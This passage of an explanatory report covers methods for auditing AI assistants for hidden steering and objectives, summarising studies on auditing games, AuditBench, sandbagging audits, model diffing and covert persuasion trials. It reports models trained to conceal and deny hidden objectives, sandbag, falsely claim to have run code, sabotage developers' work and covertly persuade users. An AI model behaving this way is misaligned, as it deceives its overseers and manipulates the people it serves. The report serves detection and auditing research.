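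In one example, *Mary Poppins* came 15th in a user's ranking and so did not appear. One route had never nominated the film, and switching off that route alone changed nothing. Switching off three other routes also left the film out. But with those three already off, switching off the first route as well moved the film up to sixth place, because that route had been supporting its competitors. The route therefore bears some responsibility for the film's absence, which FunnelAudit calculates as

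ρ = 1 / (1 + κ),

where κ is the smallest number of other settings that must change before this one makes a difference. For this route κ = 3, so ρ = 1/4. A setting that changes the result by itself has ρ = 1.

The method suits causes that can substitute for each other, such as the seller's instruction and the favourable review page. If either one alone makes the laptop assistant recommend A, and the assistant recommends B when both are absent, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the auditor lists only the instruction, the instruction's responsibility is zero, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

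Across 258,809 cases involving films, beauty products and online retail, one-at-a-time tests found at most 7.45% of the responsible settings. Of the items missing from the top ten, 90% to 98% stayed out under every combination of the listed settings. The recommender could still be responsible for those absences, because the list didn't include the ranking model. The list also left out the user's viewing history, so the audit couldn't attribute a missing film to the user's taste. Every item that did appear was guaranteed to have at least one responsible route, because switching off all nine routes leaves nothing to display.

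### Varying both sides of a chat

An auditor can adapt the counterfactual bots by giving several copies of the assistant the same opening messages from a recorded conversation. One simulated shopper then continues with the original shopper's preferences, while others follow rules such as accepting every suggestion or choosing at random among the laptops the assistant mentions. The difference between the first shopper's results and the others' shows what the preferences add to simply following the assistant. To find out what the seller's instruction adds, the auditor has to repeat the runs without that instruction.

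Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, distinguish audits that change the recommendations from audits that change the user's own responses. A crossed design changes both, running every version of the assistant with every type of user. These are invented results for the laptop shop, with half of the simulated shoppers leaning each way:

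| Share of conversations that end with A | Shopper leans towards A | Shopper leans towards B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction favours A | 83% | 53% | 68% |
| No instruction | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Instruction favours B | 65% | 11% | 38% |

The instruction to favour A adds 8 points for shoppers who already lean towards A and 28 for the others, an average of 18. The shopper's lean makes a difference of 50 points without an instruction and 30 points when the instruction favours A. Because each effect depends on the other factor, the auditor can report the instruction's effect for each lean, and the lean's effect with and without the instruction. Giving one figure for how much of the result comes from the shopper and how much from the assistant would be a mistake. The auditor assigns the leans, so they can't be confounded with the instruction as they might be in a chat log.

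### Does the assistant or the user prevail?

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly crossed experiment in which three open-weight models acted as assistants and a fourth played the user. Each of the ten scenarios set two legitimate values against each other, either independence against security or concern for others against power. The researchers pushed the assistant towards one value with a system prompt or by editing its hidden states, and instructed the simulated user to favour the same value or the opposite one. A linear probe measured which value the assistant's hidden states leaned towards at each of ten turns.

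Without instructions, all three assistants leaned towards independence and concern for others. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the average score fell on the side the model already favoured in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which of them was pushing for it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's existing bias determines which side prevails.

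This result depends on counting any score above zero as a win for the favoured side, but the uninstructed assistants already scored above zero. If two equal pushes cancelled out, the score would return to that starting level and the favoured side would "win" without having pushed any harder. Subtracting the uninstructed assistant's score would show which push had moved the score further.

The researchers also warn that early success can fade. In the conversations where a system prompt pushed Qwen3-14B towards independence and the user favoured security, the score was 2.10 at the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 afterwards. But the user's opening message was the same in every condition, so the user began to push only after the first reply. Qwen's score also fell by 0.87 over the conversation when neither side had instructions. Much of the drop may therefore come from the user's resistance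 and the ordinary course of the conversation, with the instruction still having some effect.

The design has seven of the nine possible combinations. It never pairs an instructed assistant with an uninstructed user, so it can't show the effect of the assistant's instruction alone. The same model played the user in every conversation, and real people may be more persuasive or less consistent.

### An experiment with people

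Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured influence in both directions with 266 people and 50 controversial topics. GPT-4o argued against each person's view for at least ten minutes. For some participants, its instructions also included personal details and earlier opinions. A control group read a statement against their view and could search the web. These are the average changes on a five-point scale:

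| Group | Change in people's ratings | Change in the chatbot's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

With topic adjusted for, talking to the standard chatbot changed people's ratings by 0.12 points more than reading a statement did. The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger than this estimate. The corresponding figure for the chatbot was 1.20 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed far more than the people did.

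However, the two figures have different baselines. The people's change is relative to a control group whose ratings also moved, perhaps partly because people seldom answer the same question identically twice, while the chatbot's is relative to a printed statement, which can't change. A better control would be the same chatbot after a conversation with someone who asked questions but didn't argue. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 1.20 came from the user's arguments and how much would have happened in any long conversation.

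The ratings in the table also have no direction, since a person who became more opposed to the chatbot's view counts the same as one who was persuaded. The distance between the person's view and the chatbot's is more informative. With the standard chatbot, it fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 89 of the 166 conversations across both chatbot groups, the distance narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. An auditor who measured only the people would have missed most of the movement.

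The researchers also say that personalisation amplified the change on both sides. The experiment provides little evidence of this for people, because the two chatbots' estimated effects on them differed by only 0.06 points, about a third of the standard error of either estimate.

### Where chatbots differ from feeds

Copying a real user is harder with a chatbot than with a feed, because a feed ranks items that already exist, while a chatbot writes new text that depends on the user's words. A bot can watch the same next YouTube video as a real user, whatever the sidebar shows. But a recorded chat message may not fit if the chatbot replies differently, so a simulated user has to write new messages.

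Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that the form of help people received was related to how they asked for it. Participants solved game puzzles with an assistant based on GPT-5.5, which always had the best next move in its input. The assistant could explain the position or just give the move, depending on the conversation. Participants chose how to ask, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

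The baselines used for feeds also need changes to work for chat. Chat has no equivalent of a chronological feed, and randomly chosen words would be gibberish. An auditor can randomize which laptop the assistant recommends, but the model still has to write the case for it and may argue better for one laptop than another. Resampling, however, is easier with a chatbot than with a feed, because someone studying a feed from outside usually sees only what the platform chose to show.

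Simulated shoppers should therefore vary in how they write as well as in which laptop they prefer. Two shoppers may both lean towards B, but one asks "Which should I buy?" and the other explains that she needs a large screen for spreadsheets. If the instruction shifts recommendations by 25 points for the first shopper and 5 for the second, a test with only one style of message would give a misleading estimate for the shop's customers as a whole.

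## Looking for a target that nobody has disclosed

The comparisons so far all start with a suspected target, such as laptop A. Sometimes a rival or a former employee alleges that the assistant favours a particular maker, and the auditor can test that suspicion directly. At other times the auditor only wants to know whether the assistant has any hidden objective, and has to search for one. The auditor may then know neither the target nor the trigger (the condition under which the steering occurs). If the search finds a suspected target, the auditor still has to test it like any other.

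### Swapping in other beneficiaries

Suppose somebody alleges that the assistant favours laptops from a company called Alder. The favouritism may come from training, so there may be no instruction to remove. The auditor can instead write one description of a laptop, put Alder's name on it, and ask the assistant many times whether to buy it. The auditor then repeats the test with the names of makers that nobody suspects, which serve as placebo beneficiaries. These are invented results:

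| Maker named in the description | Replies that recommend the laptop |
|---|---|
| Alder (suspected) | 64% |
| Birch | 61% |
| Cedar | 48% |
| Elm | 47% |
| Hazel | 44% |

Alder is 14 points above the average of the four placebos. But Birch, one of those placebos, is nearly 15 points above the average of the other three, so a gap of this size can appear for a maker that nobody suspects. With 19 comparable placebos, Alder would rank first by chance only one time in 20, so ranking first would be stronger evidence.

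The placebos have to resemble the suspected beneficiary in price, fame and reputation. If Alder's laptops break less often, its name carries useful information, and an honest assistant would favour it too. The placebos must also not share in the benefit. If Alder and Birch have the same owner, Birch's 61% supports the suspicion.

A beneficiary can also be a group of users. For *AuditBench*, a benchmark of hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor can test for this by submitting the same work several times and changing whether the user is from Anthropic or another laboratory. Højmark and colleagues made a similar swap when they trained contrastive beliefs into copies of a model, which an auditor can use to test a suspicion about whose preferences the model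 follows.

All these tests can miss favouritism that has a trigger. If the assistant favours Alder only when the shopper is a student, a test whose description doesn't include a student won't detect it.

### A blind audit with a known answer

To test a search, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they know and the searchers don't. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this design, the auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

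Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal this. They left the other biases out of this second stage as a test, and the model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

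Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. One team is too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but later work also suggests that access matters. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that won the same auditing game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The tools that helped most were for reading the model's internal states and searching its training data. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

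Someone who audits a commercial assistant from outside is usually in the fourth team's position.

### Success by tool and by training method

AuditBench allows a broader comparison. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make users emotionally attached. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess, one that uses only examples of discreet replies and a stronger one that also penalises confessions.

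An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| A helper writes many openings, which the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
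| A helper writes the first words of many replies, which the model completes | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Edits to hidden states that push towards honesty | 22.3% |

The models' training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. The best tool, plain-text completion, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the document-trained models, which leaves an average of about 31% on the other models. A model that has read documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them.

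Some tools made the agent perform worse. Models with the honesty edits often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these instead of better leads. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One tool showed that a model's internal states referred to programming contests, a strong hint that it was faking solutions to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

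These rates don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and the scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Someone who knew the list could name ten of the 14 behaviours at random and succeed 71% of the time. The agent did not know the list, so its successes reflect evidence.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. To win, auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, two of which were sandbagging and three innocent.

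### Training a model to state its objective

Asking the model is more direct, but a model that conceals an objective may lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then replied honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second goal in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. The prompt told the model to keep this goal confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the retrained model almost always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100%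 of the details, depending on the task.

An auditor who can read the system prompt can learn what is in it without a confession. An objective learned in training is harder to find, because the model may be unable to put it into words, and Li and colleagues did not test this case. Their instructions to keep quiet may also have given the model only a weak incentive to lie. Their training reduced how often the model obeyed its system prompt over a conflicting user from 72% to 61%, so part of the apparent honesty may be disobedience, though the researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause.

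In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained different known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for plain-text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one point. On a public copy of the reward-pleasing model, released by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

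False confessions are a serious problem for this method. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the adapter on seven other hidden behaviours. The adapter described some of them every time and others never. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports were of behaviours the model did not have. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the false reports, but they have to train it separately for each model, using the data from that model's fine-tuning (additional training that adapts an existing model).

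A confession therefore needs a baseline too. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies from two models that sandbagged, but also in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that did not. The 17-point difference is evidence, but a single confession is weak evidence on its own.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If fine-tuning introduced the hidden objective, the natural reference is the model before fine-tuning. Comparing the outputs or internal states of the two models is called model diffing.

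Kocher and colleagues use logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the change is

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v(x; after fine-tuning) − ℓ_v(x; before fine-tuning).

They run both models on the beginnings of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. This can reveal changes that nobody would see in the replies. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Alder" by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, a one-in-a-million chance of writing the name becomes about seven in a million. The model will still almost never write it there, but the rise is easy to measure.

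On the public copy of the reward-pleasing model, the list included "chocolate" and other words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish and multilingual texts also produced colour words, which matched a bias about replies in Spanish. But Kocher and colleagues knew the biases when they matched words to them. An auditor who doesn't know them can use the list for suspicions to test. "Chocolate" is a good lead, but Kocher and colleagues also counted "math" and "Tech", which would fit many objectives.

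In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare internal states instead. They average the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then add it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it writes. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking brought up cake in its answers to unrelated requests. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

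The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues' method did better on such mixtures. The methods are harder to rank in general because researchers score them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that one study counts the individual inputs a method flags, while another grades a written description of the whole model. Access to internal states may also matter less than expected. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model that only reads both models' replies and describes the differences performs about as well as a method that uses internal states.

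This comparison misses any favouritism towards Alder that the earlier model already had, and it also picks up harmless changes such as a politer tone. A better reference would be a model with the same fine-tuning but without the suspicious data, though usually only the developer could make one.

### When the earlier model is missing

Outside auditors seldom have the earlier model. If they have the weights of the suspected model and another company's model, they can compare the internal states of those two instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) demonstrates this for models with different architectures. But few of the differences auditors find will be hidden objectives.

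If the company lets customers fine-tune its model, an auditor can test a named suspicion without knowing the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer weights to show it openly. Their measure is

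R = score after limited training / score after full training.

They tried this on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but other researchers needed a large search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

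The weakness of that comparison is its controls. Safety training may make a model resist recommending drugs, so the difference could reflect how hard each behaviour is to teach. The researchers' test of Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, is more convincing. They compared distress with two harmless habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds, and also compared Gemma with two models that lack the tendency. An auditor who suspects favouritism towards Alder could train some copies to praise Alder and others to praise each placebo maker, since these behaviours would be similarly hard to teach. Kane and colleagues have not yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

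An auditor who can only chat with the assistant can still swap beneficiaries, compare its replies with those of other assistants, and save each version's replies to compare with the next version's.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose an assistant steers one conversation in 500. In those conversations it raises the share of shoppers who choose Alder by 70 points, from 20% to 90%, and in the rest it does nothing. The average shift is

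70 × 1/500 = 0.14 points.

The auditor would need about 1.3 million conversations on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 20% to 20.14%. An auditor who knew the trigger would usually need only ten. The effect on the steered shoppers is still large. A shop with ten million conversations a year would steer 20,000 of them, and about 14,000 more shoppers would choose Alder.

An average divergence can also miss a hidden target. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a model close to its reference on ordinary chat can still favour a hidden beneficiary in rare conditions.

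Average scores hid evidence of sabotage in a blind test at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its average scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, largely by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour. The other two saboteurs had said outright in some transcripts that they meant to cause damage, but their averages did not set them apart because all five models misbehaved in various ways.

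The choice of reference mattered here as well. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the saboteurs' average scores were well above those of the Claude model then in public use. The two innocent models also scored well above it, so using it as the reference would have made all five models look suspicious.

An auditor should therefore read the most extreme conversations as well as calculate the average. If the assistant pushes Alder on a student in one of them, the auditor can run that conversation many times with and without the detail that the shopper is a student. The new runs are necessary because a few of the thousands of transcripts will look suspicious by chance.

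### What a negative audit shows

Finding nothing is stronger evidence that an assistant has no hidden objective when the search is more likely to find one that exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant has a hidden objective, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such an objective 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it would succeed 22% of the time, as the AuditBench agent did on the hardest models, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

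A negative result can support a claim such as "this search finds implanted objectives of this kind in 58% of attempts, and it found none here", but not the claim that the assistant has no hidden objective. Treutlein and colleagues qualify their result in a similar way. Their test suggests that Anthropic's audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but they did not train their sabotaging models to hide, and a model that recognises an audit might behave well until it is over.

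A negative result can be stronger when the auditor suspects a specific target. If the auditor tests Alder against 19 placebos, with students and with everyone else, and Alder ranks in the middle each time, a large preference for Alder in those conversations is unlikely. The result provides little evidence about other makers or about triggers the auditor did not try.

These success rates come almost entirely from implanted objectives, and objectives that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Researchers usually implant one behaviour that can be described in a sentence, using data about little else, and Minder and colleagues showed that such narrow training can leave easily visible traces. A tendency that developed gradually from millions of varied examples might leave no such trace. The training data might also contain no description of it, in which case plain-text completion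 would have nothing to reproduce. On the other hand, researchers train their models to conceal the implanted behaviour, which ordinary training may not do. Pradhan and colleagues found undisclosed opinions in models' advice without searching for a secret, because the opinions showed up in the replies.

Nobody knows which kind of model with an implanted objective best resembles a commercial assistant with a real hidden one. Until somebody does, an auditor should test the search on several kinds, include some models with no hidden objective, and report the lowest success rate along with the average.

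## Measuring what the steering did to people

An assistant can favour laptop A without changing what anybody buys. A shopper may never ask the question that draws out the slanted reply. She may skim the reply, distrust it, or have wanted A all along, and if it does persuade her, the effect may fade before she pays. An auditor who finds an 18-point shift in recommendations must still measure any shift in people's choices, which takes a trial that randomly assigns people to assistants.

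### The arms of a trial

Such a trial needs three groups, usually called arms. The first talks to the steered assistant and the second to the unmodified one. The third has a placebo conversation, a chat of similar length about something unrelated, such as gardening. Suppose shoppers rate laptop A from 0 to 100 before and after their conversation, with these invented results:

| Arm | Average change in the rating of A |
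|---|---|
| Steered assistant | +9 |
| Unmodified assistant | +4 |
| Placebo conversation | +1 |

The seller's instruction added 5 points, and discussing laptops with the unmodified assistant added 3. The remaining point also appeared in the placebo arm, where people talked about gardening, perhaps because answering a question once makes people think about it. Without the placebo arm, the auditor could still measure the instruction's effect but couldn't tell whether the unmodified assistant had an effect too. If the placebo arm were the only comparison, the auditor would attribute all 8 points to steering.

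### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms for another eight weeks:

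- *Stealth* (1,422 people): the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation.
- *Control* (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- *Single conversation* (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

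During that survey, people in the first two arms had a placebo conversation about their impressions of autumn. Everyone answered three questions about basic income before and after the survey conversation.

The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people in the stealth arm and for it with 519. Successful persuasion would have pushed these groups in opposite directions and could have left average support almost unchanged. The researchers therefore scored movement towards the chatbot's side as positive.

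| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, against the unmodified chatbot | 0.034 | about 0 to 0.069 |
| One overt conversation, against the placebo conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| The two untreated arms, before the survey conversation | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.037 |

The stealth effect was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the overt effect was 0.49 points. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion moved 1% of people to the side it argued for, while overt persuasion moved 21%. The stealth effect is statistically significant under the preregistered one-sided test, but its uncertainty interval just reaches zero.

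The last row of the table is a check on the trial. Participants in the control and single-conversation arms had used the same unmodified chatbot until the survey conversation, so their views should have matched, and they nearly did. The researchers could therefore pool the two arms when they estimated the stealth effect.

### Assignment and exposure

Only 60% of the stealth arm ever had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The figure was about a third after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics news story and topic suggestions to the chatbot's home page in all three arms. The 0.034 is the effect of *assignment*, averaged over everyone assigned, including people who never encountered the topic. It estimates what would happen if a company gave its chatbot this instruction.

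The effect of *exposure* is how far the message moved the people it reached. Comparing people who heard it with people who didn't would be confounded by what they chose to talk about. Velez and colleagues instead used the random assignment as an instrument, dividing its effect by the increase in exposure that it caused. Being in the stealth arm raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is

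0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

This assumes that the instruction affected people only through those conversations. In some other conversations, the chatbot mentioned basic income without clearly taking the assigned side. If those mentions changed any minds, the result is slightly too high.

Adjusting for exposure doubles the effect but leaves it at about a fifth of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues think it stays small because a passing mention is a weak message. A typical stealth conversation had about 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. The chatbot could persuade people when the topic came up. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media, and telling the chatbot to praise social media moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with telling it to be balanced.

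Repeating the message may not make it much more persuasive. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

Timing probably explains part of the gap too. People in the overt arm took the survey within minutes of their conversation, whereas people in the stealth arm might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways. A survey planned for four weeks later would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The overt effect also includes any effect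 a neutral conversation about basic income would have had, since the placebo was about autumn.

People in the stealth arm used the chatbot as much as the others, but they were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it. They had agreed to take part in a study that might show them persuasive information, so ordinary users might be less wary.

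### A reference supplied by chance

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides a baseline without an extra experimental arm. A randomly selected fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so if sponsorship had no influence, people would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time on average. This holds whether they choose carefully, choose at random or all want the same bestseller, because the selection doesn't depend on what they want. In a real shop, a publisher might sponsor books that were going to sell well anyway, and the auditor would then have to estimate how well they would have sold without sponsorship.

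| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Difference from 20% | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | +2.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | +6.8 | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | +41.2 | about −5 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | +35.5 | −5.0 |
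| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | +20.7 | about −5 |

The search page's 2.4-point difference could be due to chance. The persuading chatbot won over about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book (41.2 of 80 percentage points), assuming it put nobody off a sponsored one. Hiding the persuasion halved its effect. The last two conditions used people recruited a few weeks later, so the drop from 61.2% to 40.7% isn't a strictly randomised comparison, but recruitment worked the same way both times.

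Asking people whether the chatbot had steered them would have missed most of the steering. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its aim. Much of the steering was in how the chatbot treated the books that weren't sponsored. It described them in about 67 fewer words and added caveats far more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, although the researchers didn't vary this treatment experimentally.

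### Would people stand by the choice?

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether people endorsed their choice. Each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. They decided once straight after choosing, and again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored.

Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book, with no significant difference between conditions. Afterwards, the share fell by about 5 points in each persuasion condition, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction.

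That seems too generous. People were offered a dollar as the alternative, not the book they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. Someone can prefer a sponsored novel to $1 and still wish she had picked a different novel. Most people had also taken the dollar the first time, so they had no book to reject. Offering to exchange the book for any other in the catalogue, ideally a week later, would test endorsement more directly.

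### Why the two trials differ

Hidden persuasion moved about 14% of people to a sponsored book, compared with the neutral chatbot, but only 1% to the other side on basic income. Both persuasive chatbots hid their aim, so concealment can't explain the difference.

Part of the difference arose because the book chatbot had more opportunity to steer people. Everyone in the book trial had to choose a book with its help, whereas the stealth chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. The book buyers had also come to make a decision and asked for suggestions, and the chatbot picked the options. People in the stealth arm had asked about something else when the chatbot slipped in its remark. The remark also opposed a view they already held, whereas presumably few book buyers had a favourite to defend.

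When a conversation was about the matter itself, the results were much closer. The overt conversation about basic income moved 21% of people, and the persuading chatbot moved 34% compared with the neutral one. A laptop shop therefore resembles the book trial more closely, while a company that wants its general-purpose chatbot to shift public opinion more closely resembles the stealth trial. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to vote is closer to the book buyer, but such requests are rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

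The stakes were low in both trials. People risked no money by answering a survey, and most valued their book at less than a dollar. Someone about to spend $1,000 on a laptop may read reviews or ask a friend first, so neither trial shows how much an instruction would increase laptop sales.

### People as the reference

A shop that replaces its sales staff with an AI assistant will want to know whether the assistant persuades more than they did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for political views. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A placebo group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

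| Human persuaders | Shift compared with placebo | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over people thus depends on which people it is compared with. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found an average difference in persuasiveness of only 0.02 standard deviations between models and people. The true average could easily be zero, but results varied widely between studies.

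Speed and length account for much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted version is the right comparison for testing whether AI argues better word for word, but the shop needs the unrestricted version because it would not slow its assistant down. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer, which may have held them back.

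The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, so the researchers also tested how well they could raise donations for it. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the placebo, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts an hour may be enough for a shop, but an auditor concerned with an election would have to measure opinions on or near polling day.

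### Can simulated users replace people?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so auditors often use simulated users instead. To be useful for measuring steering, a simulated user has to react to a change in the assistant as people would. One that sounds human and gives the right answers on average may still fail to do this.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. It gave simulated users these conversations up to that point and compared their next messages with the real users' messages.

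| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

The Claude figures come from about 200 of the conversations, in which real users behaved much as they did overall. Luna's rates are closest to the real users' on average, but it didn't react to the difference between a challenge and an endorsement. It mostly disputed claims that a judge model rated as wrong, including some from the user it was playing. It also often answered a challenge by restating its request. If all of these replies count as pushback, the gap with real users disappears. Huang estimates that about half should count, which leaves a smaller gap.

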